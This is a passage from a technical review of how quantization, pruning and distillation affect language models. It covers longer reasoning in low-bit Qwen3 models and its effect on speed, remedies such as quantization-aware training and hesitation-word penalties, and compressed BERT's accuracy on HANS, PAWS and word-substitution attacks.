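The rule gives the total time for many questions, which can differ from the wait for a typical one. On three commonsense benchmarks where the 2-bit Qwen3-32B lost some accuracy but nearly always finished, its average reasoning length rose from 396 to 738 tokens while the median fell from 333 to 283. Most answers got shorter, but a few very long ones nearly doubled the average, so a user would usually get a quick reply and occasionally wait much longer.

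A benchmark with a token limit can cut those long answers short. Alimaskina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on graduate-level science questions with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Higher limits raised the 16-bit model's accuracy. The 2-bit model's accuracy stayed almost flat while its reasoning got longer, much of it written after the model had already produced an answer. A speed test that stops at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens would make 2-bit reasoning look better than it is.

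### Why per-token speedups differ so much

A per-token speedup of 1.2× to 1.4× leaves little room for longer answers, but some measurements are far more favourable. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, timed Qwen3-8B on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card. At 16 bits the model took up 15.3 GB and needed 9.88 milliseconds per token. At 4 bits it took up 3.8 GB and needed 3.77 milliseconds, which makes it 4 times smaller and 2.6 times as fast. At that speedup, inflation would have to reach 160% to cancel the gain, and none of the 4-bit averages from Lian and colleagues comes near it. (The same table's tokens-per-second column implies 3.1×. The two measures ought to agree when the card serves one request at a time, so 2.6× is the safer figure.)

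Much of the difference comes from the batch size, the number of requests that the hardware processes together. With a single request, reading the weights limits the speed, as it does on a phone. When 256 requests share each read of the weights, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and most 4-bit models still do their arithmetic in 16 bits. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) lists 4-bit speedups of 1.35× to 2.12× for single requests but only 1.02× for Gemma 3 12B at a batch size of 256. The gain also shrank from 2.12× to 1.64× on an A100 when the prompt reached 30,720 tokens. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) reports a smaller advantage at 64 requests and none by 256. In *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026), the speedup from 4-bit weights and the code that handles them fell from about 2.5× to little more than 1× at the largest batch size.

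Lian and colleagues probably batched requests in their BBH run. If the run covered the usual 100 questions, the 16-bit model wrote about 267,000 tokens in 285 seconds, or 940 per second. That is more than three times the speed Ayadi and colleagues measured for a model of the same size serving one request on an A100, and the newer H100 card alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The software used to run a quantized model matters as much as batch size. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested two programs for running 4-bit weights, using one model on one Nvidia L4 card and sending one request at a time. Marlin cut the time per token from 62.3 milliseconds to 45.2, and ExLlamaV2 cut it to 17.4. Marlin's developers had tuned it for an older generation of chips, so it could not use most of the bandwidth that the smaller weights freed. Lian and colleagues also used Marlin,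 which may partly explain why their speedup was low even with single requests.

| Test | Requests at once | Per-token speedup at 4 bits | Inflation that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, Gemma 3 12B | 256 | 1.02× | 2% |
| Lian and colleagues, Marlin on an H100 | 1–16 | 1.2–1.4× | 20–40% |
| *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Marlin on an L4 | 1 | 1.38× | 38% |
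| Ayadi and colleagues, BitsandBytes on an A100 | 1 | 2.6× | 160% |
| *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ExLlamaV2 on an L4 | 1 | 3.59× | 259% |

So 12% inflation would wipe out the gain on a busy server and hardly matter to one person with well-matched software.

### Why rounding makes a model hesitate

Lotfi and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. They gave the 16-bit and 3-bit AWQ versions of their 1.5-billion-parameter model the same text and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p ÷ q), where p is the 16-bit version's probability for a token and q is the 3-bit version's. It is zero when the two agree.

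The quantized and original models agreed most closely on digits and mathematical symbols. They disagreed most where the quantized model wrote words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which often mark a switch from one line of reasoning to another. Disagreement also rose with the original model's uncertainty about the next token (a rank correlation of 0.92). Where that uncertainty was high, these hesitation words were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates as elsewhere.

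An invented example shows why uncertainty matters. A model turns a score for each candidate token into a probability. Suppose rounding moves the gap between two candidates' scores by the same small amount, 0.3, in two places:

| Next token | Original | Quantized | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "192" after "128 + 64 =" | 98% | 97.3% | 0.001 |
| "Wait", where the alternative is "So" | 40% | 47.4% | 0.011 |

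The quantized model gets the sum right almost as often as before quantization, but it writes "Wait" noticeably more often. Each extra "Wait" can start a new line of reasoning, with more points where the model is uncertain. Rounding errors could in principle also make a model hesitate less, and the researchers present the argument as an intuition for one kind of failure, not a full causal account.

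One example of the failure is a question about the largest eight-digit number in base 2. The 16-bit model reached 255 in 1,124 tokens. The 3-bit version also reached 255, but its output then turned to whether "eight-digit" meant something else, and it ran to 5,494 tokens without settling on an answer.

To count such cases, the researchers used GPT-5 to sort the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mistakes on the 500 mathematics problems, after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. The 16-bit model made 72 mistakes, and in 19 of them (26%) it had already reached the right answer. The 3-bit AWQ version made 265 mistakes, and 139 of them (52%) were of this kind. This was the worst case, with the smallest model and the method that damaged it most. The 3-bit GPTQ version made 39 such mistakes, about twice as many as the 16-bit model, but they were only 27% of its total,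 so GPTQ mostly caused more mistakes of every kind.

The strongest evidence that hesitation words control the length of a model's reasoning is an experiment that made 50 of them more likely. The reasoning grew by up to 445% and accuracy fell by up to 34 points, while making 50 random tokens more likely had almost no effect.

### Ways to shorten the working

**Better quantization samples.** Lian and colleagues tried five kinds of sample on a 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B. Switching from Wikipedia text to mathematical reasoning written by the 16-bit model raised average accuracy from 28% to 65% and shortened the model's reasoning from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. The switch adds almost no work, since GPTQ has to read some sample anyway. They used the reasoning text for all their main post-training results, so the GPTQ inflation figures above already include this improvement. Someone who downloads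 a file made with general text may get a worse model than the ones measured there.

**Quantization-aware training.** Lian and colleagues also trained the 3-bit Qwen3-4B with DiscQuant, a method that adjusts the rounding while training on the task:

| Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy | Average working |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 73% | 8,500 tokens |
| 3 bits, GPTQ with Wikipedia samples | 28% | 30,000 tokens |
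| 3 bits, GPTQ with reasoning samples | 65% | 12,000 tokens |
| 3 bits, ParoQuant | 66% | 10,400 tokens |
| 3 bits, quantization-aware training | 68% | 9,500 tokens |

Training brought the length of the quantized model's reasoning to within 12% of the original model's. ParoQuant came close to this without such training, and with only 100 questions per benchmark, the difference between the two may be due to chance.

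*What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) finds that 4-bit weights are nearly lossless, while 3-bit weights lose much more on reasoning tasks than on others. This suggests that quantization-aware training is worthwhile mainly below 4 bits. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked at 2 and 3 bits in *Right On Q*. Earlier methods train the quantized model on answers written in advance, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and that text drifts further from the training examples as the answer gets longer. Zheng and colleagues therefore had the quantized model write the answers during training and used the 16-bit original to correct its probabilities at every token.

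With Qwen3-1.7B at 2 bits, other quantization-aware training methods gave wrong answers full of repeated text on 11.4% to 54.0% of the 500 mathematics problems. The new method cut that to 2.4%. Qwen3-4B averaged 79.9% over nine benchmarks at 16 bits, 76.3% at 3 bits and 65.0% at 2 bits. Qwen3-8B at 2 bits scored 70.7%, below the 3-bit Qwen3-4B, although its weights take up about a third more memory. The 3-bit Qwen3-4B would therefore be the better choice for a phone with little memory. Zheng and colleagues compare response lengths but do not measure how long the answers take to produce.

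Lotfi and colleagues penalized 50 hesitation words by subtracting a fixed amount from their scores at every generation step. Averaged over six kinds of quantization and five benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning became 12% to 23% shorter, and its accuracy held or rose slightly. The 3-bit AWQ version gained most. Its average accuracy rose from 29.0% to 35.2%, and the number of problems it solved but then answered incorrectly fell from 139 to 58.

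The researchers report the best penalty strength for each version, chosen on the same benchmarks, which makes those figures too favorable, although every strength they tried shortened the smallest model's reasoning. The penalty also shortened the 16-bit models' reasoning by 6% to 10%, so part of its effect is not specific to quantized models. Even with the penalty, the 3-bit AWQ model averaged 21,600 tokens, almost twice as many as the original without it. For the 32-billion-parameter model at 3 bits, the saving was 6% to 10%.

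A cruder penalty on every token that has already appeared did worse. When Lian and colleagues tried it on AIME problems, stronger settings shortened the reasoning but often lowered accuracy, presumably because calculations have to repeat some numbers.

Prompting the 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to think shortened its reasoning on the Python exercises by 16% and left accuracy at 90%. Telling it not to restate earlier steps shortened the reasoning by 30% but lowered accuracy to 81%. At 3 bits, all three prompts that Lian and colleagues tried lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points.

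To stop loops, Alimaskina and colleagues used a program that checked whether any string of 20 tokens had appeared at least four times within the last 1,024. When one had, the program returned the model's answer if it had already given one, and otherwise started again with the 16-bit model. This raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score on the mathematics problems from 17.2% to 74.2%. In the group of cases where 2-bit reasoning had run at 0.23× the original model's speed, the estimated speed rose to 2.21×. Where the 2-bit model failed outright, the program fell back on the 16-bit model so often that the speedup was only 1.09×.

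### What would carry over to a phone

Lian et al., Lotfi et al. and Alimaskina et al. did not measure inflation on a phone. Lian et al. ran everything on H100 server cards. Reasoning length depends on the weights and on how the program picks each token, not on the chip's speed, so the same 4-bit model should produce about as much text on a phone as on a server. However, phone software often uses its own 4-bit formats, which none of the inflation tests covers.

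Some phone programs also quantize activations, which could lengthen answers further. Lotfi and colleagues tested FlatQuant, a method that quantizes the weights, the activations and the cache of earlier results. With all three at 8 bits, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 2% more. With all three at 4 bits, it wrote 34% more, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 55% more, and both lost at least 10 points of accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model hardly changed, but it is too large for most phones.

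The per-token gain should be larger on a phone than in the server tests, because a phone handles one request at a time. *Disaggregated Quantization* (2026) tested a desktop machine under the same condition. With weights compressed from 16 bits to 2.5, a 6.4-fold reduction, the machine generated tokens 3.82 to 4.15 times as fast. The gain fell short of 6.4× because parts of the model stayed at 16 bits. If a phone gained even half as much from 4-bit weights, the speedup from a good 4-bit method would easily outweigh its longer answers.

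That comparison is partly academic, since many phones cannot hold the 16-bit version at all. The practical choice is often between 4 bits and 3. When memory limits decoding, a 3-bit file can be at most 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 times as fast per token as a 4-bit one, so the working must not grow by more than a third. Applying the break-even rule to the average inflation that Lian and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B gives:

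| Method | Growth in working, 4 bits to 3 | Best possible net speedup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParoQuant | 1.19× | 1.12× | 72.8% → 66.4% |
| GPTQ | 1.33× | 1.00× | 71.6% → 67.1% |
| AWQ | 3.5× | 0.38× | 73.2% → 45.7% |
| HQQ | 3.7× | 0.36× | 70.7% → 55.4% |

With these methods, going down to 3 bits saves memory but little or no time, and it makes the answers worse.

The server tests also exaggerate how much longer reasoning would delay answers on a phone. Lian and colleagues simulated longer reasoning on a card handling 64 requests. When the reasoning grew by 10%, the 90th-percentile wait rose by 33%, from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds, because each long answer held its place on the card and delayed other users' requests. A phone has no such queue, so 10% more reasoning should lengthen the wait by about 10%, plus any slowdown as the phone heats up.

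Even so, the waits would be long. Qwen3-4B takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits, so a phone that reads 60 GB per second could generate at most about 30 tokens per second. At a more realistic 20, an average BBH puzzle would take 2 minutes 23 seconds with the AWQ file and 4 minutes 34 seconds with the plainly rounded one, and the user might see nothing until the model finished reasoning. Memory could be a tighter limit than time. The test that had phones write 20 essays in a row capped the model's context at 2,048 tokens, which is less than Qwen3-4B's average reasoning length on BBH even before quantization.

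Better quantization samples and quantization-aware training are the remedies best suited to phones, because the developer does the work once and the phone runs the finished file with no extra computation. The penalty on hesitation words needs no training, but the published word list is in English and the tests cover only mathematics, programming and science questions. The loop detector could return an earlier answer on a phone, but the phone usually couldn't restart with the 16-bit model and would have to send the question to a server or give up.

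## Compressed BERT models on shifted and adversarial inputs

Two studies of how compression affects BERT on unfamiliar or deliberately altered text reached seemingly opposite conclusions. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee et al., 2021) found that distilled and pruned models lose much more accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text than on the usual tests. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2021) found that 8-bit quantization made BERT five times as accurate under a word-swapping attack.

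### Test sets that break the usual cues

Du and colleagues trained BERT-base and its compressed versions on three tasks. They tested each model on ordinary held-out examples and on examples where a cue that works in the training data leads to the wrong answer.

| Training data | What the model decides | Misleading cue | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies another | the sentences share their words | HANS |
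| FEVER | whether evidence supports or refutes a claim | wording of the claim alone | two "symmetric" sets |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | the questions share their words | PAWS-wiki and PAWS-qqp |

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. In half of the pairs, the first sentence implies the second. "The doctors visited the lawyer", for example, does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same. A model that answers "implies" whenever the words match scores 50%, the same as guessing. PAWS similarly pairs questions such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?".

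The compressed models were two distilled versions of BERT, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and versions of BERT-base pruned during training. Du and colleagues also trained two six-layer models without distillation. One kept BERT's first six layers, and the other was trained from scratch. They trained every model with the same learning rate for five passes through the data and averaged each score over three runs.

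| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric set 1 | QQP | PAWS-wiki | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 | – |
| 20% of weights pruned | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 90.7 | 47.2 | 1.088 |
| 60% of weights pruned | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 90.2 | 45.9 | 1.132 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 1.159 |
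| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 | 89.9 | 46.8 | 1.162 |
| BERT's first six layers | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 | 90.0 | 46.0 | 1.155 |
| Six layers from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 90.0 | 46.4 | 1.130 |

DistilBERT scored 1.9 points below BERT-base on MNLI and 8.6 points below it on HANS. Pruning 20% of the weights raised the MNLI score slightly but lowered the HANS score by 4.3 points, so a developer who checked only MNLI would have seen only the improvement. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads left the MNLI score almost unchanged but lowered the HANS score by 4.3 to 6.1 points.

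The pattern is weaker in other results. DistilBERT lost 7.0 points on the first symmetric FEVER set compared with 1.7 on the ordinary one, but on question pairs it lost 1.0 point on QQP and 0.8 on PAWS-wiki.

### Measuring relative bias

Du and colleagues summarise these losses in a measure they call relative bias:

gap = (usual score − shifted score) ÷ usual score

relative bias = gap of the compressed model ÷ gap of BERT-base

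A value above 1 means that the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT-base does. For the model with 60% of its weights pruned, the calculation on MNLI and HANS is:

- BERT-base: (84.2 − 59.8) ÷ 84.2 = 0.290
- Pruned model: (83.4 − 52.8) ÷ 83.4 = 0.367
- Relative bias: 0.367 ÷ 0.290 = 1.266

A model that matched BERT's MNLI score but guessed at random on HANS would reach 1.40, so 1.266 is about two thirds of the way from BERT's value to 1.40.

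Relative bias can improve even when a model gets worse. With 70% of the weights pruned, accuracy fell on both MNLI and HANS, but relative bias improved to 1.249 because accuracy fell further on MNLI. A model that guessed on every example would have no gap between the two scores. The MNLI and HANS scores are therefore more informative than their ratio.

### How much of the loss comes from size

BERT-base scored 59.8% on HANS, less than 10 points above guessing, and DistilBERT lost most of that margin. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that BERT gets about 98% of the HANS pairs right when matching words do signal implication. If both models match that rate here, BERT-base solved about 22% of the pairs where matching words are misleading, and DistilBERT about 4%.

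The six-layer models trained without distillation did nearly as badly as DistilBERT, with average relative biases of 1.130 and 1.155 against its 1.159. The smaller size alone accounts for at least four fifths of the amount by which DistilBERT's relative bias exceeds 1. Du and colleagues still conclude that the compression process plays a significant role. They note that the small model trained from scratch did best, and that three models with the same number of attention heads removed scored differently on HANS, from 53.7 to 55.5.

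Neither point is strong, because HANS scores vary a lot by chance. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. With three runs per model, a difference of one or two points on HANS could easily be due to chance.

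The training code matters too. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports HANS scores for BERT models of six sizes under two training programs:

| Model | Parameters | HANS, standard program | HANS, researchers' own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4.4 million | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Mini | 11.3 million | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| Small | 29.1 million | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Medium | 41.7 million | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| Base | 110 million | 54.0 | 69.0 |
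| Large | 340 million | 72.0 | 77.8 |

The uncompressed models with up to 42 million parameters all scored close to chance. The table also shows how much a result depends on the baseline. DistilBERT's drop on HANS would be about 3 points against a BERT-base that scored 54, but about 18 points against one that scored 69.

Size is not the whole explanation either. The version of BERT with 40% of its weights pruned has about as many parameters as DistilBERT (65.4 million against 66 million), but its average relative bias was lower, at 1.101. It still had all twelve layers, so depth may matter more than the parameter count. And 20% pruning lowered BERT's score on HANS by 4.3 points, though it removed too little to make BERT a small model. The cause hardly matters to a developer choosing a model for a phone, since the six-layer model is less reliable on such text however it was made. It does matter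 for fixing the problem, because a better compression method cannot restore an ability that a small model has no room for.

### Shortcut learning

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue, such as word overlap, that predicts the right label often enough for a model to learn it but has little to do with the task. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The first sentence implies the second in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in the other 261. But 133 of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence and not in the second, so a model can handle them with another shortcut. That leaves 128 clear counterexamples among 392,702 training pairs.

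In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) traced BERT's advantage on such tests to its ability to generalise from these few counterexamples. Where they were too scarce, pretrained models did no better than models trained from scratch. This explains why compression could damage the HANS score first. What a network learns from 128 pairs contributes almost nothing to its MNLI accuracy, so a pruning or distillation method designed to preserve that accuracy could easily lose it.

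Du and colleagues split MNLI's test pairs into easy ones, which a model could get right from the second sentence alone, and hard ones. With 40% of the weights pruned, accuracy was 16.1 points higher on easy pairs than on hard ones, and with 85% pruned the gap was 22.7 points. Both groups come from the ordinary test set, so the comparison doesn't involve distribution shift. However, pruning 85% of the weights badly damages the model in general, so part of the wider gap may reflect the greater difficulty of the hard pairs.

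In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT on MNLI, froze its weights, and searched for attention heads and feed-forward layers to delete, repeating the search with 12 random seeds. With half of these components deleted, all 12 reduced models stayed within about 3% of the original on MNLI, but their accuracy on one type of HANS sentence containing "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One model did fairly well on sentences with swapped subjects and objects but badly on "if" sentences, and another did the reverse. With 70% deleted, almost none of the models could handle the misleading pairs, though they still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI.

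Every reduced model kept the same nine attention heads. Four of them link words that appear in both sentences, which is the information a word-overlap shortcut needs. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT learns these simple heads early and later adds others that build on them to handle harder cases. Pruning removes the later heads first. Removing the shortcut heads instead does not help, because handling the harder cases also depends on them, and accuracy on the misleading pairs collapses.

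### A remedy that softens the teacher

Du and colleagues propose a training method, which they call robust model compression, that stops the small model from becoming too sure of easy examples. It has four steps:

1. Prune BERT to five levels, from 20% to 85%, and record the loss of each version on every training example.
2. Calculate how much the loss varies across the five versions. High variation marks a hard example.
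3. Turn the variation into a difficulty d, from a chosen minimum up to 1 for the hardest example.
4. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power d, rescale them to add up to 1, and train the compressed model mainly on the result.

Suppose the teacher gives the three MNLI labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. For the hardest example, d is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. For an easy example with d = 0.5, the minimum that Du and colleagues used for MNLI, they become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The student still learns the right label, but training pushes it less to rely on whatever cue made the example easy.

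| Training method | 40% pruned: MNLI | 40% pruned: HANS | MiniLM: MNLI | MiniLM: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.0 | 54.7 | 83.1 | 51.4 |
| Distillation from BERT trained on the task | 84.1 | 56.2 | 83.1 | 53.7 |
| Same softening for every example | 84.2 | 56.5 | 82.7 | 53.8 |
| More weight on low-confidence examples | 84.0 | 56.7 | 83.2 | 55.6 |
| More weight on examples BERT got wrong | 83.8 | 56.3 | 82.8 | 55.7 |
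| Robust model compression | 84.2 | 58.6 | 83.7 | 57.8 |

The method recovered most of the HANS loss without lowering the MNLI score, and it set its softening level without using the shifted test sets. It beat the best competing method by about 2 points on HANS for each model, which is close to the difference that chance can produce. It also lowered the 40%-pruned model's average relative bias from 1.101 to 0.990. MNLI and FEVER contributed about equally to that drop, and QQP contributed very little. On FEVER, the 40%-pruned model scored higher than BERT-base on both symmetric sets. The method needs extra training time to produce the five pruned versions, but the model that runs on the phone is the same size as before.

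Du and colleagues did not report results for the same method on an uncompressed BERT, so it is unclear whether the method repairs damage from compression or improves any model that relies on shortcuts.

### Studies that found less harm

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) found evidence for the second possibility in *A Win-win Deal*, where they pruned BERT on the same three tasks. The models kept at least 95% of their usual performance with up to 70% of the weights in BERT's layers removed. Ordinary pruning slightly improved the results on HANS and PAWS, the opposite of what Du and colleagues had found.

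One difference is the length of training. On MNLI, Liu and colleagues trained BERT for three passes through the data and then pruned it over another five, whereas Du and colleagues trained every model for five in total. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that BERT relies less on word overlap when it is larger or trained for longer. So some of the improvement Liu and colleagues saw may come from the extra training.

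They also warn that PAWS scores can mislead. In PAWS-qqp, 71.8% of the pairs differ in meaning, and a model that relies on word overlap labels most of those pairs as having the same meaning. A model so damaged that it is only guessing can therefore score higher than an intact one. Liu and colleagues saw PAWS scores rise abnormally when they pruned 70% to 90% of the weights, while performance on ordinary question pairs collapsed.

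They then changed the training goal to give less weight to examples that a shortcut could solve. This raised the HANS score of a full-size RoBERTa from 68.3 to 76.2. A RoBERTa with half its layer weights removed under the same goal scored 75.2 on HANS, and its MNLI score was 1.7 points below that of the ordinary full model. Under this goal, pruning half the weights lowered the HANS score by about one point, much less than the 7.9 points gained by changing the goal.

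Distilled models have shown a more persistent gap. Li, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *How to Select One Among All?*, compared a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa with six-layer students of 82 million:

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, the teacher | 90.2 | 78.2 |
| DistilRoBERTa, ordinary training | 83.8 | 58.6 |
| Same student, best distillation method | 87.2 | 68.6 |

The best method gradually introduced the teacher's answers and added training examples written to expose disagreements between teacher and student. It recovered about half of each gap. Distillation on the task thus helped the student on unfamiliar text, but the student still trailed its teacher by 9.6 points on HANS, compared with 3.0 on MNLI.

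Recent work on image models suggests the same mixture of causes. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) found large differences between distillation methods when the training images contained misleading cues. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) trains a student to avoid the cues its teacher relied on early in training, but notes that severely compressed students may still need those cues to tell classes apart.

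### Does the small model copy the large one?

Xu and colleagues asked how closely a compressed model behaves like its original, which they call its loyalty. They define two measures:

label loyalty = share of inputs on which both models choose the same label

probability loyalty = 1 − √D

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' probabilities. If P is the original's set of probabilities, Q the compressed model's, and M the average of the two:

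D = ½ Σ P log(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q ÷ M)

As an invented example, suppose the original model gives three labels probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the compressed model gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Both choose the first label, so they agree fully. With base-2 logarithms, which make the measure run from 0 to 1, D is 0.035 and the probability loyalty is 0.81. Probability loyalty reflects a change in confidence that label agreement does not, which matters for early-exit models.

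On MNLI, DistilBERT scored 82.4% and its teacher, BERT, scored 84.5%, a difference of 2.1 points. Their labels matched on 88.9% of inputs and differed on the other 11.1%. If one of the two models was right each time they disagreed, DistilBERT got 6.6% of inputs wrong that BERT had right, and 4.5% right that BERT had wrong. The gains offset most of the losses in the average score, so replacing BERT with DistilBERT would change far more answers than the 2.1-point difference suggests.

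DistilBERT changed about 11% of BERT's answers on MNLI, but retraining BERT without compressing it changes about 7%. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of MNLI labels. Compression therefore seems to account for only about 4 of the 11 points, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies used different MNLI test data.

Training a compressed model to match the teacher's probabilities raises loyalty because it optimises nearly the same quantity that loyalty measures. With this training, an 8-bit BERT reached a label loyalty of 94.0% and a BERT with 45% of its heads pruned reached 93.3%. Both are about as close to the original as a retrained copy would be.

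Loyalty doesn't measure whether the teacher is right. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small text generator on data in which "tha" replaced every "the", then distilled it into a student, which picked up the misspelling. A perfectly loyal copy of BERT would likewise inherit its failures on HANS.

### Word-substitution attacks and the 8-bit result

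Xu and colleagues also attacked each model with TextFooler, which Chen and colleagues had used among other attacks on early-exit models. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find the ones that affect the model's output most, then replaces those with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes or it runs out of replacements. After-attack accuracy is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly.

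| Model | MNLI accuracy | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, the teacher | 84.5 | 8.1 |
| BERT's first six layers | 81.1 | 4.4 |
| DistilBERT | 82.4 | 5.9 |
| 45% of attention heads pruned | 80.9 | 9.1 |
| 8-bit, quantized after training | 80.7 | 40.2 |
| 8-bit, quantized after training, then trained further | 82.9 | 7.1 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 83.4 | 6.8 |

DistilBERT was slightly easier to fool than BERT, and the undistilled six-layer model was easier still. Size again explains at least as much of the difference as distillation does. The effect of quantizing after training was far larger than any of these differences, but further training eliminated it.

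Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularisation, keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. On this account, the quantized model no longer follows the small quirks of the data that an attack exploits, but it relearns them with further training. The loss of the robustness gain after further training is consistent with this. The accuracy is harder to explain, because less overfitting usually helps on ordinary test data, where the quantized model lost 3.8 points.

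Another explanation is that rounding hinders the attack without making the model more robust. TextFooler uses small changes in the model's probabilities to decide which words to swap. If rounding makes those changes coarse or erratic, the attack chooses poor swaps. The quantized model had the lowest probability loyalty of the methods tested, 80.8%, so its probabilities had changed. Under this explanation, further training would make the probability changes informative again and let the attack succeed.

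The attack made 91.6 queries on average against the quantized model and 89.6 against the original. A failed attack has to try every substitution before giving up, so the quantized model would probably have received many more queries if it had truly withstood the attack on two inputs in five. This evidence is indirect, and Xu and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

Low precision alone does not protect the model, since the one from quantization-aware training also computes in 8 bits and kept only 6.8% accuracy under attack. The order of the steps therefore matters. When Xu and colleagues pruned BERT, distilled it and quantized it last, it kept 38.4% accuracy under attack but lost 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy compared with the version before quantization.

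### A later replication, and what the attacks measure

Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, found the same gain with different software, two other datasets and three attacks. They quantized the models to 8 bits after training and tested them on 1,000 examples from SST-2, a set of film reviews, and Emotion, a set of tweets. The table shows after-attack accuracy before and after quantization.

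| Model | Attack | SST-2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | 6.0 → 27.0 | 2.0 → 19.9 |
| BERT | PSO | 7.0 → 16.0 | 7.8 → 13.5 |
| BERT | PWWS | 12.0 → 55.7 | 6.9 → 29.3 |
| DistilBERT | TextFooler | 3.7 → 27.0 | 1.5 → 15.7 |
| DistilBERT | PSO | 7.0 → 16.5 | 5.7 → 9.7 |
| DistilBERT | PWWS | 14.2 → 45.5 | 5.4 → 27.3 |

The gain appeared in all twelve comparisons, and accuracy on unaltered text barely changed, so the gain does not require the large accuracy loss that Xu and colleagues saw. Neshaei and colleagues argue that low-precision weights make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

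Their result may have a simpler explanation, because they generated the altered texts before feeding them to both the original and the quantized model. If they built the texts to fool the original, some would fail against any slightly different model. Such texts transferred poorly in a test by Li and colleagues, who attacked several models with TextFooler, pooled the results and gave every model the same pool. BERT scored 89.8% on the MNLI part of the pool, higher than its 84.6% on the ordinary test. Across seven tasks, DistilBERT was again weaker than BERT, but by a modest margin, averaging 75.9 to BERT's 80.2. Xu and colleagues report separate query counts for every model, which suggests that they attacked each one directly, so poor transfer is a less likely explanation for their result.

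Many of the altered texts are also bad tests. In one of Neshaei and colleagues' examples, the attack turned "this is a refreshingly novel ride" into "this is a refreshfully novel twit". The original BERT called the result negative and the quantized one called it positive. That counts as a success for quantization, though a human reader might hesitate to call the altered text positive. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people check the output of automatic attacks and found that about 90% of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled the human readers. An after-attack accuracy of 8.1% therefore exaggerates how fragile BERT is, and a rise to 40.2% partly reflects a model keeping its old answer after the meaning has changed.

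### How both studies can be right

Du and colleagues tested compressed models on HANS, a fixed set of sentences that keep the same words but change the grammar. Xu and colleagues used TextFooler, which searches for the weak points of each model it attacks by changing words while keeping the grammar. A compression method could easily help on one test and hurt on the other. Removing attention heads lowered scores on HANS but raised accuracy after TextFooler attacks by one point.

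The studies also covered different methods, but they agree where they overlap most closely: Du and colleagues found DistilBERT worse than BERT on HANS, and Xu and colleagues found it worse under attack. The striking improvement came from quantization after training, which Du and colleagues did not test, and Xu and colleagues did not run their quantized model on HANS. An 8-bit BERT keeps all twelve layers and every attention head, so it might avoid the loss that comes with a smaller network, but neither study tested that.

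## Pruned and quantized language models on varied tasks and dialects

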